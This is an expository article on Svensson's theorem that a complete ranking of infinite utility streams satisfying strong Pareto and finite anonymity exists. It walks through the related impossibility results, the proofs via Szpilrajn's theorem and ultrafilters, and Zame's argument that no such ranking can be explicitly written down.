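# Svensson's theorem on ranking infinite utility streams

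## What problem does the theorem solve?

Svensson's theorem is a result in welfare economics, the branch of economics concerned with whether one state of society is better than another. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that there is a complete ranking of all possible distributions of well-being across infinitely many generations. Such a ranking can place one distribution above another whenever some generation is better off and none is worse off, without favouring any generation for coming early. Set theorists and moral philosophers have since become interested in the result, partly because the proof shows that a ranking exists without constructing one.

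The theorem is about ranking infinite utility streams, which are sequences x = (x1, x2, x3, ...) in which the number xn is the utility, or well-being, of generation n. In the stream (1, 1, 1, ...) every generation is equally well off, while in (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) only the first has any utility. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) sets out the standard model, which simplifies by assuming that each generation lives for one period and that all generations are the same size, and by ignoring differences within a generation. The utilities come from a fixed set of possible levels, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1, or only 0 and 1.

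### Equal treatment and endless sums

The wish to treat generations alike is older than the mathematics. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, held that the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, so that a utilitarian owes posterity the same concern as contemporaries. He allowed one exception: the effects of an act on later people, and even the existence of those people, are less certain. The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save, and began by refusing to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones. That practice, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". (He worked out the discounted case later in the same article all the same.)

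With a finite number of generations, a utilitarian can rank distributions by adding up the generations' utilities. The total ranks every pair of distributions, rises whenever one generation gains and no other loses, and stays the same when two generations trade places. With infinitely many generations, there is usually no finite total. The streams (1, 1, 1, ...) and (2, 2, 2, ...) both add up to infinity, although every generation is better off in the second. The running total of (1, −1, 1, −1, ...) alternates between 1 and 0, so it has no limit.

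Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that the rate of enjoyment has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and adding up the amounts by which enjoyment falls short of it. If society approaches Bliss fast enough, the total shortfall is finite, and the best plan is the one that makes it smallest. This works for the saving problem Ramsey had in mind, but it leaves many streams unranked. For example, if Bliss is 1, the total shortfall is infinite for both (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, ...).

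In the 1960s economists turned to comparing the running totals of streams, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits to Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. Under their overtaking criterion, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always at least as high as the other's. The criterion correctly ranks (2, 2, 2, ...) above (1, 1, 1, ...), but it can't rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...). The running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, ... for the first stream and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, ... for the second, so the stream with the higher total changes at every date.

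According to Svensson, the objective functions used in growth theory in 1980 either favoured present generations, as discounting does, or gave only an incomplete ranking. The problem was whether a ranking could avoid both defects.

### The axioms

A preorder is a relation "at least as good as" that is reflexive (every stream is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). Stream x is better than y if x is at least as good as y but not the other way round, and the two are equally good if the relation holds both ways. A preorder can also leave two streams unranked, with neither at least as good as the other. For example, under one preorder, x is at least as good as y exactly when no generation is worse off in x. Then (1, 1, 0, 0, ...) is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), but (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 0, ...) are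 unranked because each is worse for some generation. An ordering is a complete preorder, which means that for every pair of streams, either one is better or the two are equally good.

The Pareto axioms, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, require a stream x to be ranked above a stream y when no generation is worse off in x and enough generations are better off. They differ in how many must be better off. Strong Pareto requires only one, infinite Pareto (which Lauwers calls "intermediate Pareto" in his version) requires infinitely many, and weak Pareto requires all of them. An ordering that satisfies strong Pareto therefore satisfies the other two. Of the three axioms, only strong Pareto requires (1, 0, 0, 0, ...) to be ranked above (0, 0, 0, ...). Strong and infinite Pareto both require this for (1, 0, 1, 0, ...), and all three require it for (1, 1, 1, ...).

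The equal-treatment axiom is finite anonymity, under which rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations leaves a stream equally good. Thus (5, 2, 0, 0, ...) and (2, 5, 0, 0, ...) are equally good. Requiring this only for swaps of two generations is enough, because a series of swaps can produce any finite rearrangement. Finite anonymity and strong Pareto together rank some pairs of streams that neither axiom ranks alone. For example, swapping the first two entries of (0, 2, 0, 0, ...) gives (2, 0, 0, 0, ...), which is equally good. By strong Pareto, (2, 0, 0, 0, ...) is better than (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), so (0, 2, 0, 0, ...) is also better than (1, 0, 0, 0, ...).

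### Why only finitely many generations may trade places

Anonymity is restricted to finite rearrangements because an infinite rearrangement can amount to a pure gain. The stream (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...) has zeros at places 1, 3, 5, ... and ones at places 2, 4, 6, .... Moving the zeros to places 3, 5, 7, ... and the ones to places 1, 2, 4, 6, ... uses every entry once, fills every place, and gives (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Unrestricted anonymity would therefore make the two streams equally good. But the second differs from the first only in that generation 1 has 1 instead of 0, so it is better by strong Pareto. Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, credit this conflict to Luc Van Liedekerke, who published it in 1995.

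Weakening the Pareto axiom does not remove the difficulty. Lauwers compares a stream in which 99 generations out of every 100 have utility 1 with a stream in which one in every 100 does, the rest having 0. Both contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so each is a rearrangement of the other, yet infinitely many generations are better off in the first. He also repeats an example by Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel in which the difficulty arises even with weak Pareto. The odd generations 1, 3, 5, ... have utilities 1, 1/3, 1/5, ..., and the even generations 2, 4, 6, ... have utilities 2 − 1/2, 2 − 1/4, 2 − 1/6, .... If the generations are written in the order ..., 5, 3, 1, 2, 4, 6, ..., their utilities rise steadily from near 0 to near 2. Shifting every utility one step to the left raises generation 3 from 1/3 to 1, generation 1 from 1 to 1.5, generation 2 from 1.5 to 1.75,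 and so on in both directions. Everyone is better off, although the new stream is only a rearrangement of the old one.

No finite rearrangement can do this, because the generations that trade places have the same finite total utility as before, so if one of them gains, another loses.

Finite anonymity is a fallback, and probably weaker than what Sidgwick and Ramsey wanted. An ordering can satisfy it and still place (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) above (0, 1, 0, 1, ...), only because the good periods come one step sooner. Lauwers takes this preference as a sign of impatience, and notes that one can rule it out without giving up strong Pareto by also requiring indifference to infinite rearrangements that only shuffle entries within successive blocks of a fixed length. Goodman and Lederman similarly object that finite anonymity is compatible with criteria, such as overtaking, that depend on the order of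 the generations in time. Still, anyone who believes in equal treatment should accept at least finite anonymity, so an impossibility theorem that assumes no more than this is hard to dismiss.

### Diamond's theorem

The American economist Peter Diamond published the first such theorem in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) and attributed it to Menahem Yaari. According to the theorem, when utilities can take any value from 0 to 1, no ordering of the streams satisfies all three of strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity in the supremum distance.

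The supremum distance between two streams is the largest difference between them in any one period or, if there is no largest difference, the smallest number that no difference exceeds. The streams (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, ...) are 0.01 apart. The stream (0, 0, 0, ...) and a stream with a single 1 in the thousandth place are 1 apart. An ordering is continuous in this distance if, whenever a sequence of streams converges to x and each of them is at least as good as y, x is also at least as good as y, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". A small enough change in a stream therefore cannot move it past another that was strictly better or worse.

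Opinions differ on how much is lost by giving up continuity. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no convincing argument against continuity, but Lauwers regards it as technical and open to manipulation, because a different distance gives a different condition. For example, if any two distinct streams count as 1 apart, no sequence of other streams approaches a given stream, so every ordering is continuous. The supremum distance is also less neutral than it looks, since it treats a gain of 1 for a single generation as a change a hundred times larger than a gain of 0.01 for every generation forever. Svensson himself thought that continuity in this setting "also reflects a value judgment" (quoted in Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2021), *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*). It would therefore be natural to drop continuity and see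 whether the conflict goes away.

### No numbers, even for zeros and ones

A social welfare function gives each stream a real number, with higher numbers for better streams. Such a function can easily satisfy either of the two ethical axioms alone. A discounted sum satisfies strong Pareto, and a function that gives every stream the same number satisfies finite anonymity, though it is useless as a ranking. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no social welfare function satisfies both axioms. Their proof does not assume continuity, and it works even if the only utility levels are 0 and 1.

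Suppose there were such a function, W. Let q1, q2, q3, ... be a list of the rational numbers between 0 and 1, in any order. For each real number p between 0 and 1, let x(p) be the stream with a 1 in place n if qn is below p, and a 0 otherwise. If the list begins 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, then x(0.6) begins (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...). Infinitely many rationals in the list lie above p, so x(p) has infinitely many zeros. Let y(p) be the same stream with the first 0 changed to a 1. In the example, y(0.6) begins (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, ...). One generation gains and none loses, so by strong Pareto W(x(p)) is less than W(y(p)). These two values bound an interval on the number line.

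For any number r larger than p, x(r) has a 1 everywhere x(p) does, and infinitely many more 1s, because infinitely many rationals lie between p and r. To show that x(r) is better than y(p), we consider two cases.

If x(r) also has a 1 in the place where y(p) has its extra 1, then no generation is worse off in x(r) than in y(p) and infinitely many are better off, so x(r) is better by strong Pareto. If x(r) has a 0 there (as with p = 0.6 and r = 0.65, where the extra 1 belongs to the rational 2/3), we can swap the extra 1 in y(p) with a 0 from a place where x(r) has a 1. By finite anonymity, the swapped stream has the same value as y(p). x(r) now has a 1 everywhere the swapped stream does, and in infinitely many other places, so it is again better by strong Pareto.

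So W(y(p)) is less than W(x(r)), and the interval for r lies above the interval for p. The same is true for every pair of real numbers between 0 and 1, so no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so every real number between 0 and 1 would have a different rational number assigned to it. But all the rationals can be put in a single infinite list, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so W cannot exist.

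Diamond's theorem follows because every continuous ordering that satisfies strong Pareto has a social welfare function. To construct it, we compare any stream x with utilities from 0 to 1 to the constant streams (c, c, c, ...). The constant stream is at least as good as x when c = 1 and at most as good when c = 0. The constant stream changes continuously in the supremum distance as c rises from 0 to 1, so continuity of the ordering implies that it is as good as x for some value of c. Strong Pareto implies that there is only one such value. We define W(x) as that value, which makes W a social welfare function for the ordering. Basu and Mitra's result then implies that the ordering cannot satisfy finite anonymity.

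The argument needs the full strength of strong Pareto, since only one generation gains between x(p) and y(p). *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams* (Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero, 2009) extended the impossibility to a weaker axiom, infinite Pareto. With weak Pareto, the answer depends on which utilities are possible. If they are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ..., then the utility of the worst-off generation is a social welfare function that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity, because the minimum rises when everyone gains. Dubey and Mitra proved in 2011 that such a function exists exactly when the set of utility levels contains no subset ordered like the integers. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) found that the same condition applies if the axiom also covers cases in which all but finitely many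 generations gain and nobody loses. Diamond's domain, the numbers from 0 to 1, contains such a subset (..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ...), so no social welfare function on it satisfies both weak Pareto and finite anonymity.

However, a ranking does not need to assign numbers to streams. The lexicographic order compares two streams by the first generation whose utility differs between them. It is complete and satisfies strong Pareto, but with utilities from 0 to 1 no real-valued function represents it. The reason is much the same as in the proof above: for each number s, the values of the streams (s, 0, 0, ...) and (s, 1, 0, ...) would bound an interval, and the real line cannot contain uncountably many disjoint intervals. An ordering can therefore be explicitly defined and still have no social welfare function. The lexicographic order does not treat generations equally, since it gives the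 first absolute priority. But neither Diamond's theorem nor Basu and Mitra's rules out an ordering that satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity if it need not be continuous or represented by numbers. The remaining question is whether such an ordering exists.

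## How does Svensson prove that a complete ranking exists?

Svensson proved that some complete ranking satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity for streams with utilities from 0 to 1, the domain of Diamond's theorem. The proof starts with the Suppes-Sen grading principle, an incomplete ranking that already satisfies both axioms. It then applies a theorem of the Polish mathematician Edward Szpilrajn, which states that every incomplete ranking of this kind can be extended to a complete one. The same argument works for any set of utility levels.

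Svensson also showed that some of these orderings are continuous. Diamond's theorem rules out continuity in the supremum distance, so Svensson used a different one, which Alcantud and Dubey (2016), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, define as d(x, y) = min{1, |x1 − y1| + |x2 − y2| + ...}. This distance is the sum of the differences over all generations, or 1 if that sum is more than 1. The streams (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and (0.51, 0.51, 0.51, ...) are only 0.01 apart in the supremum distance, but they are 1 apart in Svensson's because their differences have an infinite sum. Two streams are close only if their differences have a small sum, so fewer sequences of streams converge, and continuity is a weaker requirement.

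The difference matters for any ordering that goes by total utility. Let the first k generations have utility 1/k each and all later ones 0. The total is 1 for every k, so these streams are all better than (0.5, 0, 0, ...). As k grows, they converge to (0, 0, 0, ...) in the supremum distance, but (0, 0, 0, ...) is worse than (0.5, 0, 0, ...), which breaks continuity. In Svensson's distance they stay 1 away from (0, 0, 0, ...), so the problem does not arise. According to *Intergenerational Preferences and Continuity* (Estevan, Maura and Valero, 2024), Kuntal Banerjee and Tapan Mitra later proved a general result for a class of distances that includes most of those in common use. If streams with a total of 1 can come arbitrarily close to (0, 0, 0, ...) in one of these distances, no ordering that satisfies both axioms is continuous in it. Within the class, Svensson's continuity condition is the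 strongest that the two axioms allow.

### The grading principle

The grading principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and the economist Amartya Sen, ranks x at least as high as y when some finite rearrangement of x gives every generation at least what it has in y. For example, let x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, ...) and y = (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, ...), with 0.5 for every generation from the third onwards. Generation 1 is better off in x and generation 2 is better off in y, so strong Pareto alone does not rank them. But swapping the first two entries of x gives (0.4, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, ...), which is better than y for the first two generations and equal for the rest. The principle therefore ranks x above y.

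The principle is a preorder. It is reflexive because leaving every entry in place counts as a finite rearrangement. For transitivity, suppose that a finite rearrangement of x gives every generation at least what it has in y, and a finite rearrangement of y gives every generation at least what it has in z. If we apply the first rearrangement to x and then the second to the result, every generation has at least what it has in the rearranged y, and so at least what it has in z. Together the two rearrangements move only finitely many entries, so they count as a single finite rearrangement of x.

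The principle also satisfies finite anonymity, since a stream and its rearrangement each rank at least as high as the other. Strong Pareto takes more work. If no generation is worse off in x than in y and at least one is better off, then x ranks at least as high as y. But strong Pareto requires x to rank strictly higher, so we also have to show that y does not rank at least as high as x.

Suppose some finite rearrangement of y gave every generation at least what it has in x. It would then also give every generation at least what it has in y, and give some generation more. This is impossible, because the generations that trade places in a finite rearrangement keep the same total utility. So no such rearrangement exists, and x is strictly better than y.

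The same argument shows that two streams are equally good under the principle only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. The principle ranks x above y exactly when some finite rearrangement of x is a Pareto improvement on y.

The principle leaves most pairs of streams unranked. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that if we draw every utility in two streams independently and at random from the numbers between 0 and 1, the principle ranks the streams with probability 0. Each generation has an even chance of being better off in the first stream, so the probability that the first is at least as good for all of them is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × ..., which is 0. Rearranging the first stream does not change this probability, and there are only countably many finite rearrangements, so the probability that any of them makes the first stream at least as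 good for every generation is also 0. The second part of Svensson's proof therefore has to rank almost all pairs.

### Completing the ranking

Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order (a preorder in which no two different things are equally good) extends to a complete one. Svensson needed the more general version for all preorders, which Kenneth Arrow had published in 1951, because streams that are rearrangements of each other are different but equally good. In this version, every preorder has an ordering that keeps all its rankings, including the strict ones, so if the preorder places a above b, the ordering does too. If strict rankings didn't have to stay strict, the theorem would be trivial, because an ordering that makes all streams equally good would keep every ranking of the form "a is at least as good as b".

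Applied to the grading principle, the theorem gives an ordering of all streams, and both axioms carry over. Whenever x is a Pareto improvement on y, the principle places x strictly above y, and so does the ordering. Whenever x is a finite rearrangement of y, the principle ranks each at least as high as the other, and the ordering keeps both rankings, so the streams remain equally good. This completes Svensson's proof. (Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, use a variant that adds no further ties.)

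*Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) gives a two-step proof of Szpilrajn's theorem for partial orders. With small changes, the proof also works for preorders.

The first step is to rank one new pair. Suppose a preorder leaves x and z unranked, and we put x above z. By transitivity, everything at least as good as x must then rank above everything that z is at least as good as. We add only these rankings, and must check that none contradicts an old one. Suppose the preorder already placed a above b, but we had to add that b is at least as good as a. We would add this only if b was at least as good as x, and z at least as good as a. But then z was at least as good as a, a was better than b, and b was at least as good as x, so z was already ranked at least as high as x. This is impossible because x and z were unranked. A similar check shows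 that the enlarged relation is transitive. The same argument works if we put z above x instead.

On a finite set, repeating this step eventually ranks every pair. For an infinite set, the second step uses Zorn's lemma. We consider all the preorders that extend the original one and keep its strict rankings, and we order these preorders by the same kind of extension. In any chain of them, each preorder extends the ones before it, so we can combine all their rankings into a single preorder. It is transitive because any two of its rankings already occur together in some member of the chain, and it keeps strict rankings because no member reverses one. Every chain therefore has an upper bound, so by Zorn's lemma there is a maximal preorder, meaning one with no larger extension. This preorder must be complete, because if it left some pair unranked, the first step would extend it further.

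The proof uses the axiom of choice in the form of Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to it given the other standard axioms of set theory. We would not need the axiom if all streams fitted into a single list, because we could then go through the unranked pairs in turn and rank the stream that comes earlier in the list higher. But there are uncountably many streams, so no ordinary list contains them all. A transfinite list, which continues after infinitely many entries, would also work, but the standard proof that one exists for every set again uses the axiom of choice.

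Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer (2020), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, prove Szpilrajn's theorem using logical compactness instead of Zorn's lemma. Compactness is the principle that an infinite collection of finite statements is consistent if every finite part of it is. The conditions for an ordering can be written as statements about two or three streams at a time, such as "a is at least as good as b, or b is at least as good as a". Any finite number of these statements involves only finitely many streams, and we can construct an ordering of those by repeating the first step. Compactness then gives an ordering of all streams. The proof still relies on a weak form of the axiom of choice, namely compactness for uncountably many statements.

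### What the two axioms leave open

Conversely, every ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity extends the grading principle. If the principle ranks x at least as high as y, then some finite rearrangement of x is either identical to y or a Pareto improvement on it. By finite anonymity, x is exactly as good as its rearrangement, so x is as good as y in the first case and, by strong Pareto, better than y in the second. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2005), in *Ordering Infinite Utility Streams*, credit this result to Geir Asheim, Wolfgang Buchholz and Bertil Tungodden, who had used the principle in *Justifying Sustainability* (1999) to argue for sustainable growth.

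The orderings that satisfy both axioms are therefore exactly the ones that complete the grading principle. For any pair of streams that the principle leaves unranked, the first step of Szpilrajn's proof can put either stream above the other, so some of these orderings rank the first stream higher and others the second. Alcantud (2012), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, lists this lack of uniqueness among the main criticisms of Svensson's theorem.

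For example, compare x = (0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, ...) with z = (0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, ...). Two generations have at least 0.6 in z but only one does in x, so no rearrangement of x is at least as good as z for every generation. No rearrangement of z is at least as good as x for every generation either, because one generation has 0.9 in x and none has that much in z. The principle therefore leaves x and z unranked. A utilitarian would prefer x, because the first two generations have a total of 1.3 in x and 1.2 in z, and later generations have the same in both. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off would prefer z, because the lowest utility is 0.5 in z and 0.4 in x.

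Both views are compatible with the axioms. Estevan and colleagues note that Svensson's argument works from any preorder that extends the grading principle, so one can add further rankings before applying Szpilrajn's theorem. A utilitarian can start by ranking one stream at least as high as another if its total utility up to some date is at least as high and no later generation is worse off. Every completion of this preorder puts x above z. If we instead compare the streams up to that date by their worst-off generation, then by their second worst-off, and so on, every completion puts z above x.

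But the axioms also allow rankings that neither view supports. The principle does not rank z against y = (0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, ...) either, since y has one entry of 0.8 and z has none that high. Both views place z above y, because the first two generations have a total of 1.2 in z and only 0.9 in y, and the worst-off generation has 0.5 in z and only 0.1 in y. Yet some ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity places y above z. Excluding it requires a further axiom, such as one of the equity axioms that Bossert and colleagues add.

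### A second proof, with ultrafilters

Szpilrajn's theorem gives little idea of what a complete ranking might look like. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes another proof, which builds the ranking from the streams' running totals. The overtaking criterion also compares running totals, but it leaves two streams unranked if the lead keeps changing. The second proof ranks these streams by classifying some infinite sets of dates as "large". One stream ranks above another if its running total is higher on a large set of dates.

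A free ultrafilter is a collection of sets of positive integers, which we call the large sets, with these properties:

- No finite set is large.
- If two sets are large, so is the set of numbers they have in common.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- For every set, either it or its complement is large.

It follows that any set missing only finitely many numbers is large. Either the even numbers or the odd numbers form a large set, but not both, and the definition does not determine which. The proof that free ultrafilters exist starts with the collection of all sets missing only finitely many numbers. This collection satisfies the first three conditions, and Zorn's lemma extends it to one that also satisfies the fourth. Lauwers notes that this result, the ultrafilter theorem, is weaker than the axiom of choice. Still, nobody can construct a free ultrafilter explicitly.

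Given a free ultrafilter, let x be at least as good as y if x1 + ... + xn is at least y1 + ... + yn for a large set of dates n, meaning a set that belongs to the ultrafilter. This relation is complete: if the set is not large, its complement is, and y has the higher total at every date in the complement. It is transitive because if x's total is at least y's on one large set, and y's is at least z's on another, then x's is at least z's on their intersection, which is also large. If x is a Pareto improvement on y, its total is strictly higher from the first gain onwards. The total for y is then at least as high on only finitely many dates, and a finite set is not large, so x is strictly better. If x is a finite rearrangement of y, the two totals are equal once all the rearranged generations have passed, so the streams are equally good.

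At each date, we can compare the generations so far by total utility or by any other ordering that satisfies finite anonymity and strong Pareto for that number of generations. One stream is then ranked at least as high as another if it is at least as good on a large set of dates. In the example above, x is better than z if we compare totals, but z is better if we compare the worst-off first. Both results hold whichever ultrafilter we choose, because each comparison comes out the same way at every date from the second onwards.

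Comparing running totals also makes the ordering discontinuous, even in Svensson's distance. The streams (1, 0, 0, ...) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...) both sum to 1, but the second stream's running total is below 1 at every date, so the first stream is strictly better. If we lower the first entry of (1, 0, 0, ...) by any amount, however small, the second stream's running total eventually overtakes the first's, and the second stream becomes better.

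We can remove the anomaly by ignoring differences that become arbitrarily small. Let x be at least as good as y if, for every positive number e, x's running total is higher than y's running total minus e on a large set of dates. This is still an ordering that satisfies both axioms, and it makes the two streams equally good. It is also continuous in Svensson's distance. Suppose streams that are each at least as good as y converge to x. Given e, one of these streams, z, differs from x by less than e/2 in total, so the running totals of z and x are never more than e/2 apart. On a large set of dates, z's running total is higher than y's minus e/2, so on the same dates x's running total is higher than y's minus e. The argument for "at most as good" is the same.

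In other cases the result depends on the ultrafilter. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, ..., and those of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, .... The first stream is ahead at odd dates and level with the second at even dates, so the two are equally good if the set of even numbers is large, and otherwise the first is better. For (0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...), the choice of ultrafilter determines which stream is better. The first is ahead by 0.5 at odd dates and behind by 0.5 at even dates, so it is better if the set of odd numbers is large and worse otherwise.

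Requiring the even numbers to be large would avoid the impatience of preferring (1, 0, 1, 0, ...). More generally, Lauwers shows that the ordering is indifferent to all shuffles within successive blocks of a fixed length if, for every number t, the multiples of t form a large set. Some free ultrafilters meet this condition, but it leaves many other choices open. Suppose one stream gives utility 1 to generations 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on, and 0 to the rest, while a second stream swaps the ones and zeros. The first stream leads up to date 17, the second from 19 to 179, the first again from 181 to 1,817, and so on, with each lead about ten times as long as the last. Each stream leads at infinitely many multiples of every number, so the condition does not determine which is better.

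## Can anyone write such a ranking down?

Neither proof in the previous section produces a ranking that anyone could apply, because one relies on Zorn's lemma and the other on a free ultrafilter. Fleurbaey and Michel (2003), in *Intertemporal Equity and the Extension of the Ramsey Criterion*, also used ultrafilters to obtain orderings. They conjectured that no ordering that satisfies weak Pareto and finite anonymity has an "explicit (that is, avoiding the axiom of choice or similar contrivances) description".

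The conjecture can't hold for every set of utility levels. If the only levels are 0 and 1, weak Pareto requires only that (1, 1, 1, ...) be better than (0, 0, 0, ...). Zame points out that we can meet this requirement by ranking (1, 1, 1, ...) above every other stream and making all the others equally good. Fleurbaey and Michel had a continuous range of utilities in mind. For zeros and ones, the conjecture needs a stronger Pareto axiom.

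In 2006 Zame and Lauwers each circulated a proof of a version of the conjecture. The proofs are very different, but both show that an ordering of the required kind would yield a very irregular set, of a type that mathematicians already knew they could not prove to exist with dependent choice alone.

### Tossing coins for utilities

In Zame's argument, the irregular set is non-measurable. The argument is simplest for streams of zeros and ones with strong Pareto. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each generation and give it utility 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then the set of streams in which generation 1 has utility 1 has probability 1/2, and the set of streams with infinitely many ones has probability 1. We call a set ordinary if we can build it up from single coin tosses in countably many steps, and we use ordinary sets to approximate more complicated ones. The inner measure of a set is the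 largest probability of an ordinary set inside it, and its outer measure is the smallest probability of an ordinary set that contains it. If the two are equal, the set is measurable and their common value is its probability.

An ordering of streams is the set of pairs (x, y) in which y is at least as good as x. We can choose both streams by tossing coins and ask whether this set is measurable. Zame proved that the set is never measurable if the ordering satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity.

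The proof uses a zero-one law proved by Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage. If a measurable set A contains every finite rearrangement of each of its streams, then A has probability 0 or 1. To see why, approximate A by an event E that depends only on the first n tosses, for some large n. Swapping the first n tosses with the next n is a finite rearrangement, so it leaves A unchanged and turns E into an event E′ that depends only on the next n tosses and approximates A equally well. The event that both E and E′ happen also approximates A, and its probability is the product of theirs because they are independent. The probability of A must therefore equal its own square, so it is 0 or 1.

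Suppose that the ordering is measurable, and fix a stream x. By finite anonymity, any finite rearrangement of a stream better than x is also better than x. So the streams better than x have total probability 0 or 1. (Strictly, measurability of the pairs guarantees this only for almost every x, which is enough.) Call x low if this probability is 1. A finite rearrangement of a low stream is also low, because the same streams are better than it, so the set of low streams has probability 0 or 1 too. So if we draw x and y at random, y is better than x with probability 0 or 1. By symmetry, the probability that x is better than y is the same. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and x and y are equally good with probability 1.

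Some stream z must then be exactly as good as almost every other stream. Let T be the set of streams exactly as good as z, which has probability 1. Flipping the utility of generation 1 in every stream in T, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, gives a second set, which also has probability 1 because the coin is fair. By strong Pareto, each flipped stream is better or worse than the original, so it is not exactly as good as z and does not belong to T. The two sets therefore have no stream in common, but each has probability 1, which is impossible.

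Flipping one generation's utility doesn't help if we assume only weak Pareto, so Zame raises everyone's utility. He draws utilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the zero-one law again gives a stream z that is as good as almost all others. The streams in which generation 1 has at most 3/4, generation 2 at most 15/16, generation 3 at most 63/64, and so on, have probability 3/4 × 15/16 × 63/64 × ..., or about 0.69. If we add 1/8 to the utility of generation 1, 1/32 to that of generation 2, 1/128 to that of generation 3, and so on, no utility exceeds 1 and the probability of the set does not change. Almost all the original streams were as good as z, so by weak Pareto their raised versions are better than z. This again gives two disjoint sets whose probabilities add up to more than 1, here about 1.38, which is impossible. The argument uses the same axioms and domain as the conjecture.

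### Two senses of "not explicit"

Two different conclusions follow from non-measurability, and they are easy to confuse.

The first is about which axioms a proof of existence needs. The standard axioms of set theory are the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and the axiom of choice. Much of economics and classical analysis needs only dependent choice in place of the full axiom, for instance to prove that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice are true and every set of real numbers is measurable. (A model is a structure in which given axioms hold. The surface of a sphere, with great circles as its lines, plays this role for geometry without the parallel postulate.)

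No ordering that satisfies the two axioms exists in Solovay's model. If one did, we could turn its pairs of streams into real numbers by interleaving their entries. For example, the streams (1, 0, 1, ...) and (0, 0, 1, ...) become the number with binary digits 0.100011.... This preserves probabilities, so the non-measurable set of pairs would become a non-measurable set of real numbers, and the model has none. Anything provable from a set of axioms is true in all their models, so the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice can't prove that such an ordering exists. They can't disprove it either, because Svensson's theorem holds with the full axiom of choice. When economists call these orderings non-constructive, they usually mean that the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and dependent choice alone can't prove they exist.

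Suppose we accept the axiom of choice and want a formula that determines, for any two streams, whether one is at least as good as the other. The formula may mention any real numbers and any ordinals, the numbers set theorists use to continue counting past infinity. Zame's second conclusion is that there is no such formula for which the standard axioms prove that the relation it defines satisfies both ethical axioms. He used another model by Solovay, in which the axiom of choice is true and non-measurable sets exist, but every set of real numbers defined by a formula of this kind is measurable. This model contains many orderings of the kind Svensson proved to exist, but no such formula defines any of them.

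The first conclusion does not imply the second, because someone might have found a definite formula but needed the full axiom of choice to prove that it worked. Goodman and Lederman write that the orderings "must be non-constructive, and so cannot be explicitly described", but that inference depends on the second model.

The second conclusion still allows a formula to define such an ordering in some models. In the constructible universe, a model of the standard axioms of set theory that Kurt Gödel described in the 1930s, a formula defines a transfinite list of all the real numbers, and hence of all streams. We can use this list to extend the grading principle to a complete, definable ordering that satisfies both ranking axioms. The same formula makes sense in every other model, but we can't prove from the standard axioms that the relation it defines there is complete, or that it satisfies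 the ranking axioms. So we can consistently assume that a definable ordering exists, but we can't prove that any particular formula defines one.

Constructive mathematicians have a stricter standard than either of these. They reject the law of the excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, because it lets one prove that something exists without finding it. Lauwers gives a well-known example, a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let c be √2 raised to the power √2. If c is rational, it is such a power. If c is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational. The proof doesn't use the axiom of choice, but it also doesn't determine which case holds. Many constructivists accept dependent choice, but that isn't enough to prove that the orderings exist, so the orderings fail their standard too.

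### A correction

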